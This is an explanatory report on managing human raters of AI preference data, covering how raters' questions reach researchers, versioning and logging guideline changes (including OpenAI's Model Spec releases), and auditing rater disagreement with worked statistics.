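Raters hired through a vendor can still reach researchers. OpenAI found some of its summarisation raters through two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, but all the raters worked on OpenAI's own website. In other arrangements, a question may have to pass through a team leader and the vendor's project manager before it reaches the developer. Either of them can reword it, answer it from memory or decide it isn't worth passing on.

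*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) discusses several of the practical difficulties. It draws on a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. The guide covers all kinds of labelling and reports what those managers thought worked, but it doesn't test their advice.

Vendors' staff may work while the client's managers are asleep, and hiring raters directly doesn't solve this problem. In a voluntary survey of 21 raters on OpenAI's summarisation project, 30 per cent gave their nationality as Filipino. For any who lived in Manila, a San Francisco working day would have run from about midnight to 8 a.m. in summer, making it hard to attend office hours held during that day.

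Vendors may also keep their own detailed notes for training new staff. These notes can become a second set of guidelines that the researchers didn't write. If the researchers change a rule and the notes aren't updated, new raters will learn the old rule. Tseng and colleagues would prefer a single document, but accept such notes from vendors with a long record of good work if the client's managers check them. They also advise managers to deal with annotators directly and tell them how long a reply will take, for example 24 hours. Meanwhile, the annotator should be able to set the item aside and work on others.

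The closest recent evidence on how questions get lost between companies comes from the car industry. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 specialists at six companies and four research institutes about labelling data for driver assistance and self-driving systems. A quality expert at an annotation company said the most striking thing missing from the process was a feedback loop. Without one, teams couldn't adjust while they were labelling and so repeated their mistakes. Other recurring problems included ambiguous instructions, annotators who didn't know what the labels were for, and poor hand-offs between organisations.

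These annotators were drawing boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, which is very different from choosing between two answers, but in either kind of work a chain of suppliers could stop a question from reaching the person responsible for the rule. The interviews show that specialists recognise the problem, but can't establish how often it occurs.

The number of raters is a further obstacle. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models. One internal document indicated that some projects can involve more than 10,000, according to International Business Times' summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. If each of 10,000 raters asked one question a week and each answer took five minutes, replying would take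 833 hours a week, or about 21 full-time staff. For the roughly 40 raters on InstructGPT, it would have taken a little over three hours.

On projects of this size, other contractors review raters' work, and they don't always explain their verdicts. The documents include an instruction for reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because raters who know the signs can hide them. This is a sensible way to catch cheating, but it gives wrongly suspected raters no explanation to contest. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of 404 Media's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The instruction concerns misconduct, so reviewers may well be more open about ordinary mistakes.

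SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, says AI developers rarely disclose whether they do their data work in-house or through intermediaries. It is therefore hard to say which arrangement is typical.

### What raters have said since 2024

The most detailed recent complaints come from people who rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for an investigation published in September 2025. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a passage in which one of them describes choosing the response in each pair that better fitted the guidelines.

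That worker, who had been on five projects since spring 2024, said raters typically got as little information as possible, or had guidelines that changed too fast to enforce consistently, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. Ten people can't represent the thousands who do this work, and Google also uses other rating companies. But if her account is right, raters were probably working from different versions of the rules at the same time.

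According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites a TechCrunch report, Google told GlobalLogic in December 2024 to stop letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise. The earlier guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. One rater objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

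A skip is a crude way to raise a doubt, but it works even if nobody reads it, because the item stays unlabelled until someone else takes it. A note works only if someone reads it and discounts the label. Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters judge only what they understand. It also said the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. If so, a careless rating would distort a measurement of Gemini but wouldn't directly train it.

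SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* quotes an AI worker who complained of vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. The article's writer had also done rating work through third-party companies, without knowing whose model it was for. A rater in that position can only take questions to the intermediary. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report of testimony from US data workers, also lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' problems. The union campaigns for these workers, so its report is better evidence that the complaints exist than of how widespread they are.

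No developer appears to have published how many questions its raters ask or what share of those questions get answered, so it is hard to tell whether the worst accounts describe typical projects.

### When the answers cause problems

Even a correct answer can make labels less consistent if only some raters hear it. For example, under OpenAI's instructions for scoring summaries, a summary that said anything absent from the original post could score at most 5 out of 7 on accuracy, while a 7 meant no incorrect statements or misleading implications. Raters wondered what a 6 was for, and the instructions referred them to a list of common questions. If a researcher had instead answered one rater on a private call, that rater would have started giving sixes for a reason the others didn't know about. Anyone comparing the scores later might have blamed the raters for a difference the researcher had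 caused.

Tseng and colleagues recommend sending written answers to all raters, so that everyone receives them at the same time and managers can trace later changes in the labels to changes in guidance. If a discussion takes place in person or on a video call, someone should write down what was decided.

A shared chat room avoids private answers but lets raters influence one another. Suppose someone asks whether a summary should mention the writer's age, and a confident colleague replies "never" before any researcher sees the question. If the other raters follow that advice, their labels will agree, and the shared pool won't reveal the problem. Tseng and colleagues warn that annotators of similar experience who consult each other instead of a manager may perpetuate a misunderstanding. They do find collaboration useful for objective tasks, where experienced annotators can teach new ones.

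Researchers can catch a shared mistake by labelling some items without consulting the raters, as the summarisation team did. That team also checked for gradual shifts in raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by Reddit users, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred one kind. The rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that standards had not shifted, but the check would miss a new habit that affected both kinds equally.

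Discussion between raters also makes the agreement rate a less reliable measure of the guidelines. When OpenAI's researchers had discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the project's main measure. Suppose two raters normally agree on 73 per cent of shared items, then start discussing a quarter of them and agree on 95 per cent of those. Their overall rate rises to 78.5 per cent, even without any change to the guidelines. A researcher who had just rewritten a rule could easily attribute the rise to the new wording.

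Combining several raters' labels is also less useful when the raters no longer judge independently. If three raters each choose the better response 72 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 81 per cent of the time. If two of them copy the third, the vote is right only 72 per cent of the time, so the developer gains no accuracy by paying for the two extra labels.

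Bloomberg's guide advises managers to consider limiting live questions when the task calls for subjective judgement, when they check quality with repeated items or items with known answers, or when annotators work outside the managers' hours. Preference comparisons nearly always meet the first condition, and any project with a shared pool meets the second. Following the advice literally would have meant closing OpenAI's chat room, at least to questions about particular comparisons.

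The guide's alternative is a debrief, a discussion scheduled for after raters have finished a set number of items. Raters label alone, then talk through the difficult cases with a manager, who circulates a written summary. For preference data, the developer could keep the original labels to measure agreement and store any corrections separately. Showing each rater the items in a different order also helps, because raters are then less likely to be looking at the same comparison when they talk.

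Raters' questions reach researchers more slowly through debriefs than through a chat room. A rater who misunderstands a rule may apply it wrongly to every item until the next debrief, so a longer gap between debriefs can mean more spoiled labels. Frequent debriefs make the most sense in the first weeks, when raters are new and much of the wording is untested.

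## FAQs, change notes and version numbers

A researcher's answer to a rater's question has to reach raters who missed the conversation, including those who join months later. The developer also needs to know when raters began following the answer, because comparisons made before and after may reflect different rules.

### From a chat message to a dated rule

Anthropic's raters often preferred responses with broken web links. A rater on a similar project might find a dead link and ask in the chat room whether to count it against the response. If a researcher replied that a dead link counts as a false statement, that would create a rule known only to people who read the thread. Without a reply, each rater who found a dead link would have to make up their own rule.

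The answer should then go into a log. *Writing great instructions*, a guide from the data vendor Mercor, recommends a spreadsheet called a clarification tracker. Raters add questions directly or through a form, and the leads at the vendor and the customer discuss them and reply. Mercor warns that leaving all this in Slack, though tempting, makes it very hard for newcomers to catch up. If two researchers have answered the same question differently in separate threads, a tracker also lets someone see both answers in one place.

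If a question keeps coming up, the guidelines' owner can add the answer to a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Mercor suggests that the tracker can serve as the FAQ at first, though an organised list is often worth the effort. An FAQ entry is quick to write and easy to change, so it suits an answer that nobody has tried on many cases yet. Without an FAQ, the owner has to rewrite the main text for every odd case or leave raters to search the tracker.

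Moving the answer into the main text takes more thought, because a reply about one response has to become a rule for all of them. Whoever revises the guidelines must decide whether one dead link matters if the other five work, and whether raters must open every link or only penalise the dead ones they happen to try. The people paying for the data need a say in this, since opening every link makes each comparison slower. If the answer stays in the FAQ, raters who read only the main text will keep judging truthfulness without it.

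Finally, the owner issues the new guidelines with a version number and an effective date. Without these, raters may still follow the right rule, but nobody will be able to tell later which comparisons they made under it.

### Updates and modifications

In their 2020 guide for Bloomberg, Tseng and colleagues distinguish updates from modifications. An update, or clarification, adds explanation or examples that fit the existing guidance, so earlier labels should remain valid. A modification alters or contradicts that guidance, so some earlier labels become wrong.

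Updates and modifications also need different levels of approval. The managers responsible for annotation, engineering and the product should see an update before the raters do, in case a manager objects. These managers should all discuss a modification and explicitly approve it, because someone will have to review old labels and correct or discard them. The guide advises considering a modification only when the current guidelines aren't producing the data the project needs.

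The dead-link question could lead to either kind of change. "A link that doesn't work counts as a false statement" explains an existing rule about truthfulness. "Open every link before you choose" is a modification because it gives raters a new duty, and some earlier comparisons may have come from raters who never clicked the links.

An update that only clarifies a rule can still put earlier labels in conflict with the guidelines. Tseng and colleagues suggest changing the guidelines when there is widespread confusion about a rule, but by then some raters will have acted on the interpretation that the update excludes. Suppose a dead link should have decided 1,000 earlier comparisons, and raters ignored it in 30 per cent of them. After the update, 300 labels conflict with the guidelines, even though the update contradicts nothing in the old text.

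Checking old labels is a safer way to classify a guideline change than comparing the old and new wording. Researchers can relabel a sample of earlier items that fall under the changed rule and see whether any labels change. A small sample can miss many affected labels. If none of 30 labels changes, the true share affected could still plausibly be almost 10 per cent. Researchers decide separately what to do with labels that the change has made wrong.

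Mercor recommends numbering both major and minor changes, as in 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, but doesn't define "major". A developer could reserve whole numbers for modifications. A researcher could then combine labels from versions 2.1 and 2.3 with little worry, and would know to check before adding any from version 3.0. This numbering works only if the developer classifies each change correctly.

### Bloomberg's rules for publishing a change

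Tseng and colleagues want one team, and ideally one person, to draft the guidelines and make every later change, so that the document stays readable and doesn't contradict itself. They usually recommend the annotation project manager. Other managers can first watch this person label a few items to make sure they understand the task. The engineering and product managers also check the text against their own needs, so the annotation project manager doesn't have the final say.

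Like answers to raters' questions, changes to the guidelines should go out in writing to everyone at once. The notice should give the date the change takes effect, a summary of it and its location in the document. Without the location, a project with 10,000 raters would lose 1,000 hours of work if each rater spent six minutes looking for the changed paragraph.

The effective date also belongs in the document's title and file name. Managers can use it later to work out which labels might need correcting. Raters need it because they may read on Friday about a rule that starts on Monday. Without a date, some would switch at once and others would wait.

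Raters should never keep their own copies of the guidelines. A copy on a rater's laptop doesn't change when the guidelines' owner updates the original, and the rater has no reason to suspect it is out of date. The guide recommends displaying the guidelines inside the labelling tool or, failing that, in a shared repository with version history. If email is the only option, the owner should send a file that raters can't edit, such as a PDF, and regularly check that they are using the current version. Even then, the guide recommends email only for raters who have already shown they can manage their own documents.

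A rule change can also affect the test items that managers use to check raters' work. Tseng and colleagues recommend that at least 5 per cent of a rater's items be "gold" tasks, which look like ordinary items but have answers that managers prepared in advance. If some of those answers still follow the old rule, the tool will mark raters wrong for following the new one. The owner needs to update the affected gold tasks before the new rule takes effect.

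### What to store with each label

Mercor advises clients to link each task to the version of the instructions that the annotator used. Otherwise, it warns, a client may train a model on outdated data or penalise annotators for work that was correct under the instructions at the time.

The version number isn't enough to explain why labels changed, because other parts of a preference project change too. A record for one comparison could look like this, with invented values:

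| Field | Example | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and choice | 48213, response B | Which response won |
| Guideline version | 3.0 | Which written rules the rater saw |
| Date and time | 14 May 2026, 10:42 UTC | Whether the label came before or after a chat answer or notice |
| Rater | R-117 | Whether one person's habits explain a pattern |
| Response models | A: May build; B: April build | Whether the responses changed along with the rules |
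| Tool version | 5.2 | Whether raters had the same buttons and could mark a tie |

The tool should take the guideline version from the text it displayed. Inferring it from the date would be unreliable, because a rater may have opened the page before the new version appeared or may still be using an old copy. The date is still useful because raters can change what they do without a change in version number. For example, some may do so after a researcher answers a question in the chat room between versions 2.4 and 3.0.

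Suppose raters chose the longer response 60 per cent of the time under version 2.4 of the guidelines and 50 per cent under version 3.0. The new rules may have caused the drop, but the cause could also be a new model that pads its long answers, a new group of raters or a redesigned screen. If each label is stored with its guideline version, rater, model and tool version, a researcher can compare the two guideline versions while keeping the raters, models and tool the same.

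That comparison isn't possible if the developer introduced new guidelines, a new model and a new screen on the same day, because no record could separate their effects. Introducing them a week apart would help, and so would keeping some responses from the old model in the queue for a while.

An extra field could record which rule decided each choice. If the rule on links later changed, the developer could then go straight to the comparisons it had decided. Filling in the field would slow raters down, as a similar step did for Ruggeri and colleagues' annotators. Asking for it on only a sample of items would take less time.

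### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, shows how such a document changes between dated releases. OpenAI (2024) published the first draft in May 2024 and intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines when creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had based parts of the draft on documents it already used for that work, but had not yet used the Model Spec in its published form.

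The stated purpose later changed. The overview to the October 2025 release of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not mention raters. In it, OpenAI writes that it trains its models to align with the document's principles, and describes most of the text as direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) nonetheless names humans as the primary audience, listing employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. The later releases therefore illustrate well how OpenAI revises its rules, but they don't establish what its raters read today.

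Between the 2024 and October 2025 texts, OpenAI made small but important changes to a sentence about whose instructions take priority. The 2024 version, as quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, leaves all remaining power to the developer (a company building a product on OpenAI's model) and the end user, "subject to its rules". The October 2025 version replaces "rules" with "root-level instructions" and puts "the system" ahead of developers and users. System messages are instructions that OpenAI itself adds to a conversation.

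OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* help explain the new wording. In September 2025, the company renamed the top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System"; the two levels had previously had equal authority. The new ranking could change raters' labels, though the new name alone wouldn't. Before the change, a rater could have defended a response that followed a system message over a conflicting top-level rule, but now the rule takes precedence.

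Most comparisons would come out the same way under both releases. In one of OpenAI's 2024 examples, a developer tells the model to give an algebra student only hints, and the student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The developer's instruction takes priority over the student's in both releases.

OpenAI announced five releases between September 2025 and October 2026. The table lists one change from each and shows which earlier comparisons a developer would need to check if its raters had been following the document. The first four changes come from OpenAI's notes, and the last comes from its October 2026 note, which appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of software announcements.

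| Release | Change | Earlier comparisons to check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Root ranks above System | Those where a system message conflicts with a top-level rule |
| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm guidance extends to signs of delusions and mania | Conversations with those signs |
| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Conversations with teenagers |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises | Prompts with such premises, if raters had interpreted the old text differently |
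| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI removes most detailed style guidance | Any pair in which style decided the choice |

It can be hard to tell whether a change is a clarification or a modification, even with both texts. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 release with the previous one and noticed that the principle on controlling and communicating side effects had moved from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can. According to Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, this made no practical difference given what users could already do, but Mowshowitz still regretted the change.

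One way to settle such a question is to find a comparison whose label would change. Suppose a user writes, "Clear out this folder and don't check with me." One response deletes everything, while the other stops to list files it couldn't recover. A rater could defend the cautious response under a root-level principle, but the user's explicit instruction would count for more under a user-level one. If raters would switch their choice, the revision is a modification.

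OpenAI's procedure for approving changes differs from Bloomberg's. According to OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. The company found that people could often reach consensus once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely. This process brings in more expertise than one owner could have, but makes contradictions between sections more likely unless someone edits the whole document.

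The release date of a version of OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't show when a rule started to affect a model, because OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead and training may lag behind the text. When it announced the February 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it planned to publish new versions regularly in a public repository but would no longer write a blog post for every update.

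Google publishes its guidelines for the people who rate its search results, and they include a change log. In December 2022, it added "experience" to the expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness that raters look for in a web page. Raters could already give credit for "everyday expertise", so it isn't clear how many earlier ratings the addition would have changed.

### Asking the public about the Model Spec

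OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports an attempt to find wording in the Model Spec that the public would change. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and gave their reasons. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different views, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth.

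OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model learned in that training about what people tend to like, and a different model might have produced a different figure.

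OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed a preference about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but people couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

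OpenAI classified a proposal as a clarification if what participants wanted fitted the existing principles but the wording allowed another interpretation, and as a change of principle if what they wanted conflicted with the principles. Bloomberg's distinction depends on earlier labels instead, so the two can classify the same revision differently. If the old wording allowed two interpretations, raters may have used both, so even a clarification in OpenAI's sense can make some old labels wrong.

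Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. They also considered risks that the rankings couldn't reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. Changes to the most authoritative rules were less likely to succeed.

The adopted changes were due in the next release. The September 2025 entry in OpenAI's release notes mentions clearer language about confidential system and developer messages and "several other improvements based on public input". Readers can't tell from that phrase alone which improvements were clarifications and which were changes of principle. OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to participants, so it can't be sure that the new wording matches what they wanted.

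### When the guidelines get too long

The Model Spec grew from 10 pages to 63 between its first draft and the February 2025 release, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*. At two minutes a page, reading time would rise from 20 minutes to just over two hours. Each added rule may solve a problem, but gives raters more to remember and the owner more text to check for contradictions.

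FAQs can easily come to contradict the main text of the guidelines. Suppose the main text tells raters to prefer a response that cites a source, and a later FAQ entry tells them to treat a dead link as a false statement. A response with a dead link would win under the main text but might lose under the FAQ. The owner of the guidelines could state that the FAQ takes priority, but correcting the main text and deleting the entry is better because raters then have only one rule to find.

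Related documents can also become inconsistent with the guidelines. Mercor suggests that complex projects might put the style guide in a separate file, and that reviewers should use a grading rubric to judge raters' work. If the owner changes the guidelines but forgets to update the rubric, reviewers may penalise raters for following the new rule.

Mercor's sample style guide has mistakes in its examples. In the section on language, the good and bad examples are identical. Another section recommends addressing the reader as "you", but its good example is a definition of photosynthesis that doesn't address the reader. The sample is only an illustration, but a rater would learn nothing from the identical examples and might learn the wrong rule from the photosynthesis one.

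Tseng and colleagues recommend short, simple guidelines for crowdworkers, who are paid per item and may avoid a job with complicated reading. Vendors' staff and employees can have longer documents if the work requires them, with a linked table of contents and perhaps a summary beside each item. They also recommend examples over lengthy explanations. This advice is based on managers' experience and not on measurements of how accuracy changes as guidelines grow, so a developer can't use it to determine how many pages are too many.

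Examples take up space too, so they need to help raters with difficult cases. OpenAI tries to include only a small number, often hard cases near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 release have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. An example probably won't improve labels much if raters would already agree on the case.

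Owners can also remove rules that are no longer needed. Earlier versions of the Model Spec advised models to show their work on difficult calculations before answering. OpenAI says its models had learned to do this through reinforcement learning by March 2026, and the August release removed outdated guidance for models that predated this kind of reasoning.

The October 2026 release removed much more. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts went beyond style, because the sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious" were also removed.

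Deleting a rule can be a modification even if nothing replaces it. If a style rule is deleted, raters who had used it to choose between responses would have to rely on their own taste, and might choose differently. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, that part of the task would change from prescriptive to descriptive. A change log should therefore list deletions as well as additions.

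## Using disagreement to find ambiguous wording

Two raters can interpret the same rule differently even when each is sure of its meaning. In a disagreement audit, researchers review pairs of responses that two raters judged differently and look for the guideline wording that caused the disagreement.

### The audit step by step

1. Draw a shared pool. Two raters separately label the same random sample of comparisons.
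2. Sort the pool by kind of prompt, such as medical questions or requests for jokes, and compute the agreement rate for each kind.
3. Read the disagreements in the groups with the lowest rates.
4. Ask each rater which rule they applied, before either learns what the other chose.
5. Assign a cause to each disagreement.
6. Rewrite the guidelines where their wording was the cause.
7. Have raters label fresh pairs of the same kind under the new wording, and compare the agreement rates.

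A random sample contains few examples of rare prompts. If 2 per cent of prompts are about medicine, a pool of 1,200 pairs will include about 24 medical pairs, and two or three extra disagreements would shift the agreement rate on those pairs by around 10 points. The researchers would have to add medical pairs on purpose.

Asking for reasons takes time and doesn't improve the labels much. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reviews several attempts. One team found that collecting justifications alone did not make labels more accurate. Another had workers justify their answers and reconsider them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on extra labels raised it further. When a third team made comments compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text. Reasons still help diagnose disagreements, so it makes sense to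 ask mainly about those in the worst groups. Also asking about a few pairs on which the raters agreed keeps them from assuming that a question means they made a mistake.

*What About Emotions?* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar audit. Five of the researchers labelled emotions in mobile app reviews, about 100 per round. They computed kappa for each pair of annotators and made confusion matrices, then met to link each recurring disagreement to a specific fix, such as a new example or a criterion for telling two emotions apart. For "I just love this notebook", for example, two annotators had chosen joy and a third had chosen trust. Average kappa was 0.52 in the first round with all five annotators and 0.69 across the 12 later rounds, each on new reviews. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new wording, because the annotators were also getting used to the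 task and discussing it with each other.

Motger and colleagues used confusion matrices to identify which definitions to reread. Preference labels can't be used this way, because "first response" and "second response" don't refer to any rule. Auditors of preference data therefore have to rely much more on what raters say about their choices.

### Six causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
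|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | One response is in the user's language and the other is in English, and the guidelines don't mention language | Add a rule |
| Vague term | Told to prefer "concise" responses, one rater counts words and the other looks for padding | Define the term or add a borderline example |
| Rules in conflict | The guidelines ask for caution and completeness, and each response has only one of them | State which rule takes priority |
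| Unclear prompt | The user writes "make it shorter" but attaches no text | Supply the context or drop the item |
| Careless error | A rater overlooks a wrong date in the last paragraph | Give feedback or retrain the rater |
| Difference of values | Both raters understand the rule, but only one finds a joke offensive | Keep both labels, or ask the developer to set a policy |

Missing rules, vague terms and conflicting rules are faults in the guidelines. New wording won't recover the text that a user forgot to attach or make a tired rater more attentive.

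Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide annotation problems in a similar way, based on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. Their category of "ambiguity", where the instructions don't contain enough information to determine a label, covers all three faults in the guidelines. Their term for cases where the item itself lacks that information is "impossibility". They also cite research showing that managers often treat every label with low agreement as the annotator's error and refuse to pay for it. If the rule was vague, this punishes annotators for a fault in the guidelines, and anyone who replaces them will disagree too.

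Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for subjective disagreements as well. A developer can settle a disagreement about offensive jokes by ruling that the assistant should never make them. But that is a decision about how the assistant should behave, so the person who edits the guidelines shouldn't make it alone.

The causes of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to judge, which separates unclear prompts from unclear rules. They also suggest giving the same person the same item again later. Someone who made a mistake will often choose differently the second time, while someone with a settled opinion probably won't. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found only 56 reporting this kind of repeat check.

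When two raters disagree, asking each to label the same comparison again can't show whether the wording is vague or their values differ, because a rater who has settled on a private definition of "concise" will also give the same label twice. Researchers could ask both raters which response the rule favours and, separately, which response they prefer. If they agree about the rule but not about their preference, the wording is probably clear.

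*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) relies on a weaker test. The team used about 50 pilot items to find and fix unclear rules, then had five people label each item. All five labels differed only about 1 per cent of the time, so the team concluded that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements. However, a vague term usually has two or three plausible readings, not five. If three people read it one way and two read it another, the labels split three to two, and the 1 per cent figure doesn't count that split.

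The six causes are only a working list, and a published taxonomy of diverging preferences divides them more finely. A language model can draft the first diagnosis for a person to check, as in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025).

### A worked audit

In this invented example, two raters label each of 1,200 pairs and agree on 879 of them, or 73 per cent. OpenAI reported about the same rate for InstructGPT, so the researchers are not alarmed. They then separate the 150 prompts that rest on a false premise.

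| Prompts | Pairs | Raters agreed | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 150 | 81 | 54% |
| All others | 1,050 | 798 | 76% |
| Total | 1,200 | 879 | 73% |

A different set of 150 pairs would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error estimates the typical size of that chance variation, where *p* is the agreement rate and *n* is the number of pairs:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{150}} \approx 0.041$$

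The standard error is about 4 points, so the usual margin of two standard errors on either side puts the true rate between 46 and 62 per cent, well below the 76 per cent for other prompts.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 22-point gap between the two groups, which is about five times its standard error. The researchers should still consider luck, because one group will come last however they sort the pool. If they had split the 1,200 pairs into 20 groups of 60, and the true rate in every group was 73 per cent, the worst group would typically show about 62 per cent through luck alone.

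In one of the 69 disagreements, the user asks what year Australia's capital moved from Sydney to Canberra. Sydney was never the national capital, and parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927. Response A only points out that Sydney was never the capital. Response B gives 1927, the year parliament moved to Canberra, without mentioning the mistake. One rater chose A because the guidelines tell raters to reward responses that reject a false premise. The other chose B because the guidelines also tell raters to reward responses that answer what the user meant to ask.

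The researchers blame this conflict for 46 of the 69 disagreements. In another 14, one rater hadn't noticed that the premise was false, and the remaining nine have various causes. They draft a new rule:

> If a prompt assumes something false, prefer the response that corrects it. If both responses correct it, or neither does, prefer the one that tells the user more of what they wanted to know.

Response A now wins. A developer could reasonably have chosen the opposite priority, and raters might have agreed just as often.

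Raters then label 150 fresh false-premise pairs under the new rule and agree on 107, or 71 per cent. The new rule seems to have helped, but the 17-point rise has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the true improvement is probably between 6 and 28 points.

The result is also lower than the diagnosis implied. Agreement would have been about 85 per cent if the new rule had settled all 46 conflicts and nothing else had changed. Some raters may have overlooked the new rule, or the researchers may have been too quick to blame the old rules. The researchers can check the 43 pairs that raters still disagree about to find out.

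If the other prompts stayed at 76 per cent, the overall rate would rise only from 73 to 75 per cent. A team that tracked only the overall rate could easily dismiss this as chance. Small improvements within a group are even harder to confirm. The researchers would need about 1,200 double-labelled false-premise pairs under each version of the rule to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a further rise from 71 to 76 per cent.

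### Why the retest needs fresh pairs

Suppose the researchers had instead sent the 69 disputed pairs back to the raters, and the new rule was so useless that the raters chose at random. They would agree on about 35 of those pairs by chance. With the 81 pairs they had already agreed on, the total would be 116 out of 150, or 77 per cent. The useless rule would appear to have raised agreement by 23 points, more than the invented rule did on fresh pairs.

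Relabelling all 150 old pairs would remove that distortion, because raters could also disagree on pairs they had agreed on before. But the raters may remember the old pairs, especially if a researcher has just asked about them. The researchers also wrote the rule while looking at those pairs, so it probably fits them better than it will fit new ones.

It is still reasonable to relabel old items to correct them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which concerns guessing a speaker's traits from text in several languages, had one trained annotator per language relabel the items with disagreement. The team turned recurring ambiguities into written clarifications as they went. Because only one person relabelled each item, the team couldn't tell from the new labels whether two people would read the clarified rules the same way.

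A group that came last partly through bad luck will tend to do better on fresh pairs even if nobody changes the wording. In the example with 20 identical groups, the worst one would rise from 62 back to about 73 per cent. The best protection is a control group. Researchers can randomly assign raters to the old or new wording and give both sets the same fresh pairs. The lucky or unlucky choice of group then affects both versions equally. This doubles the number of labels, and the two sets of raters mustn't discuss the rules with each other.

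### Recording the rule behind each label

An audit collects reasons for a small share of labels after the raters have made them. The guideline-centred method that Ruggeri and colleagues tested collects reasons for every label from the start.

Ruggeri and colleagues had annotators record which of 12 guidelines applied to each sentence, without showing them the classes "subjective" and "objective". The researchers kept a table linking each guideline to a class, so a program could fill in the label. They decided against asking for both the guideline and the class because annotators could pick the class first and then find a guideline to justify it.

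The two annotators who used this method recorded different guidelines in 115 cases. In 66 of them, both guidelines led to the same class, so ordinary labels would have shown only the other 49 disagreements. After discussion, the pair settled 72 cases by adopting one annotator's answer, 15 by combining the two answers, and 25 by agreeing on something neither had recorded.

Those 66 hidden disagreements matter when researchers revise the guidelines. If two people call a sentence subjective for different reasons, rewriting one of the guidelines they relied on may lead them to disagree.

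The guideline-centred method can also reduce the work of updating old labels. If the researchers decide that a guideline should lead to a different class, they change one line in the table and the program updates every affected label. If they rewrite the guideline, they can start relabelling with the items recorded under it. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that this would limit the cost of relabelling, but they didn't measure the saving.

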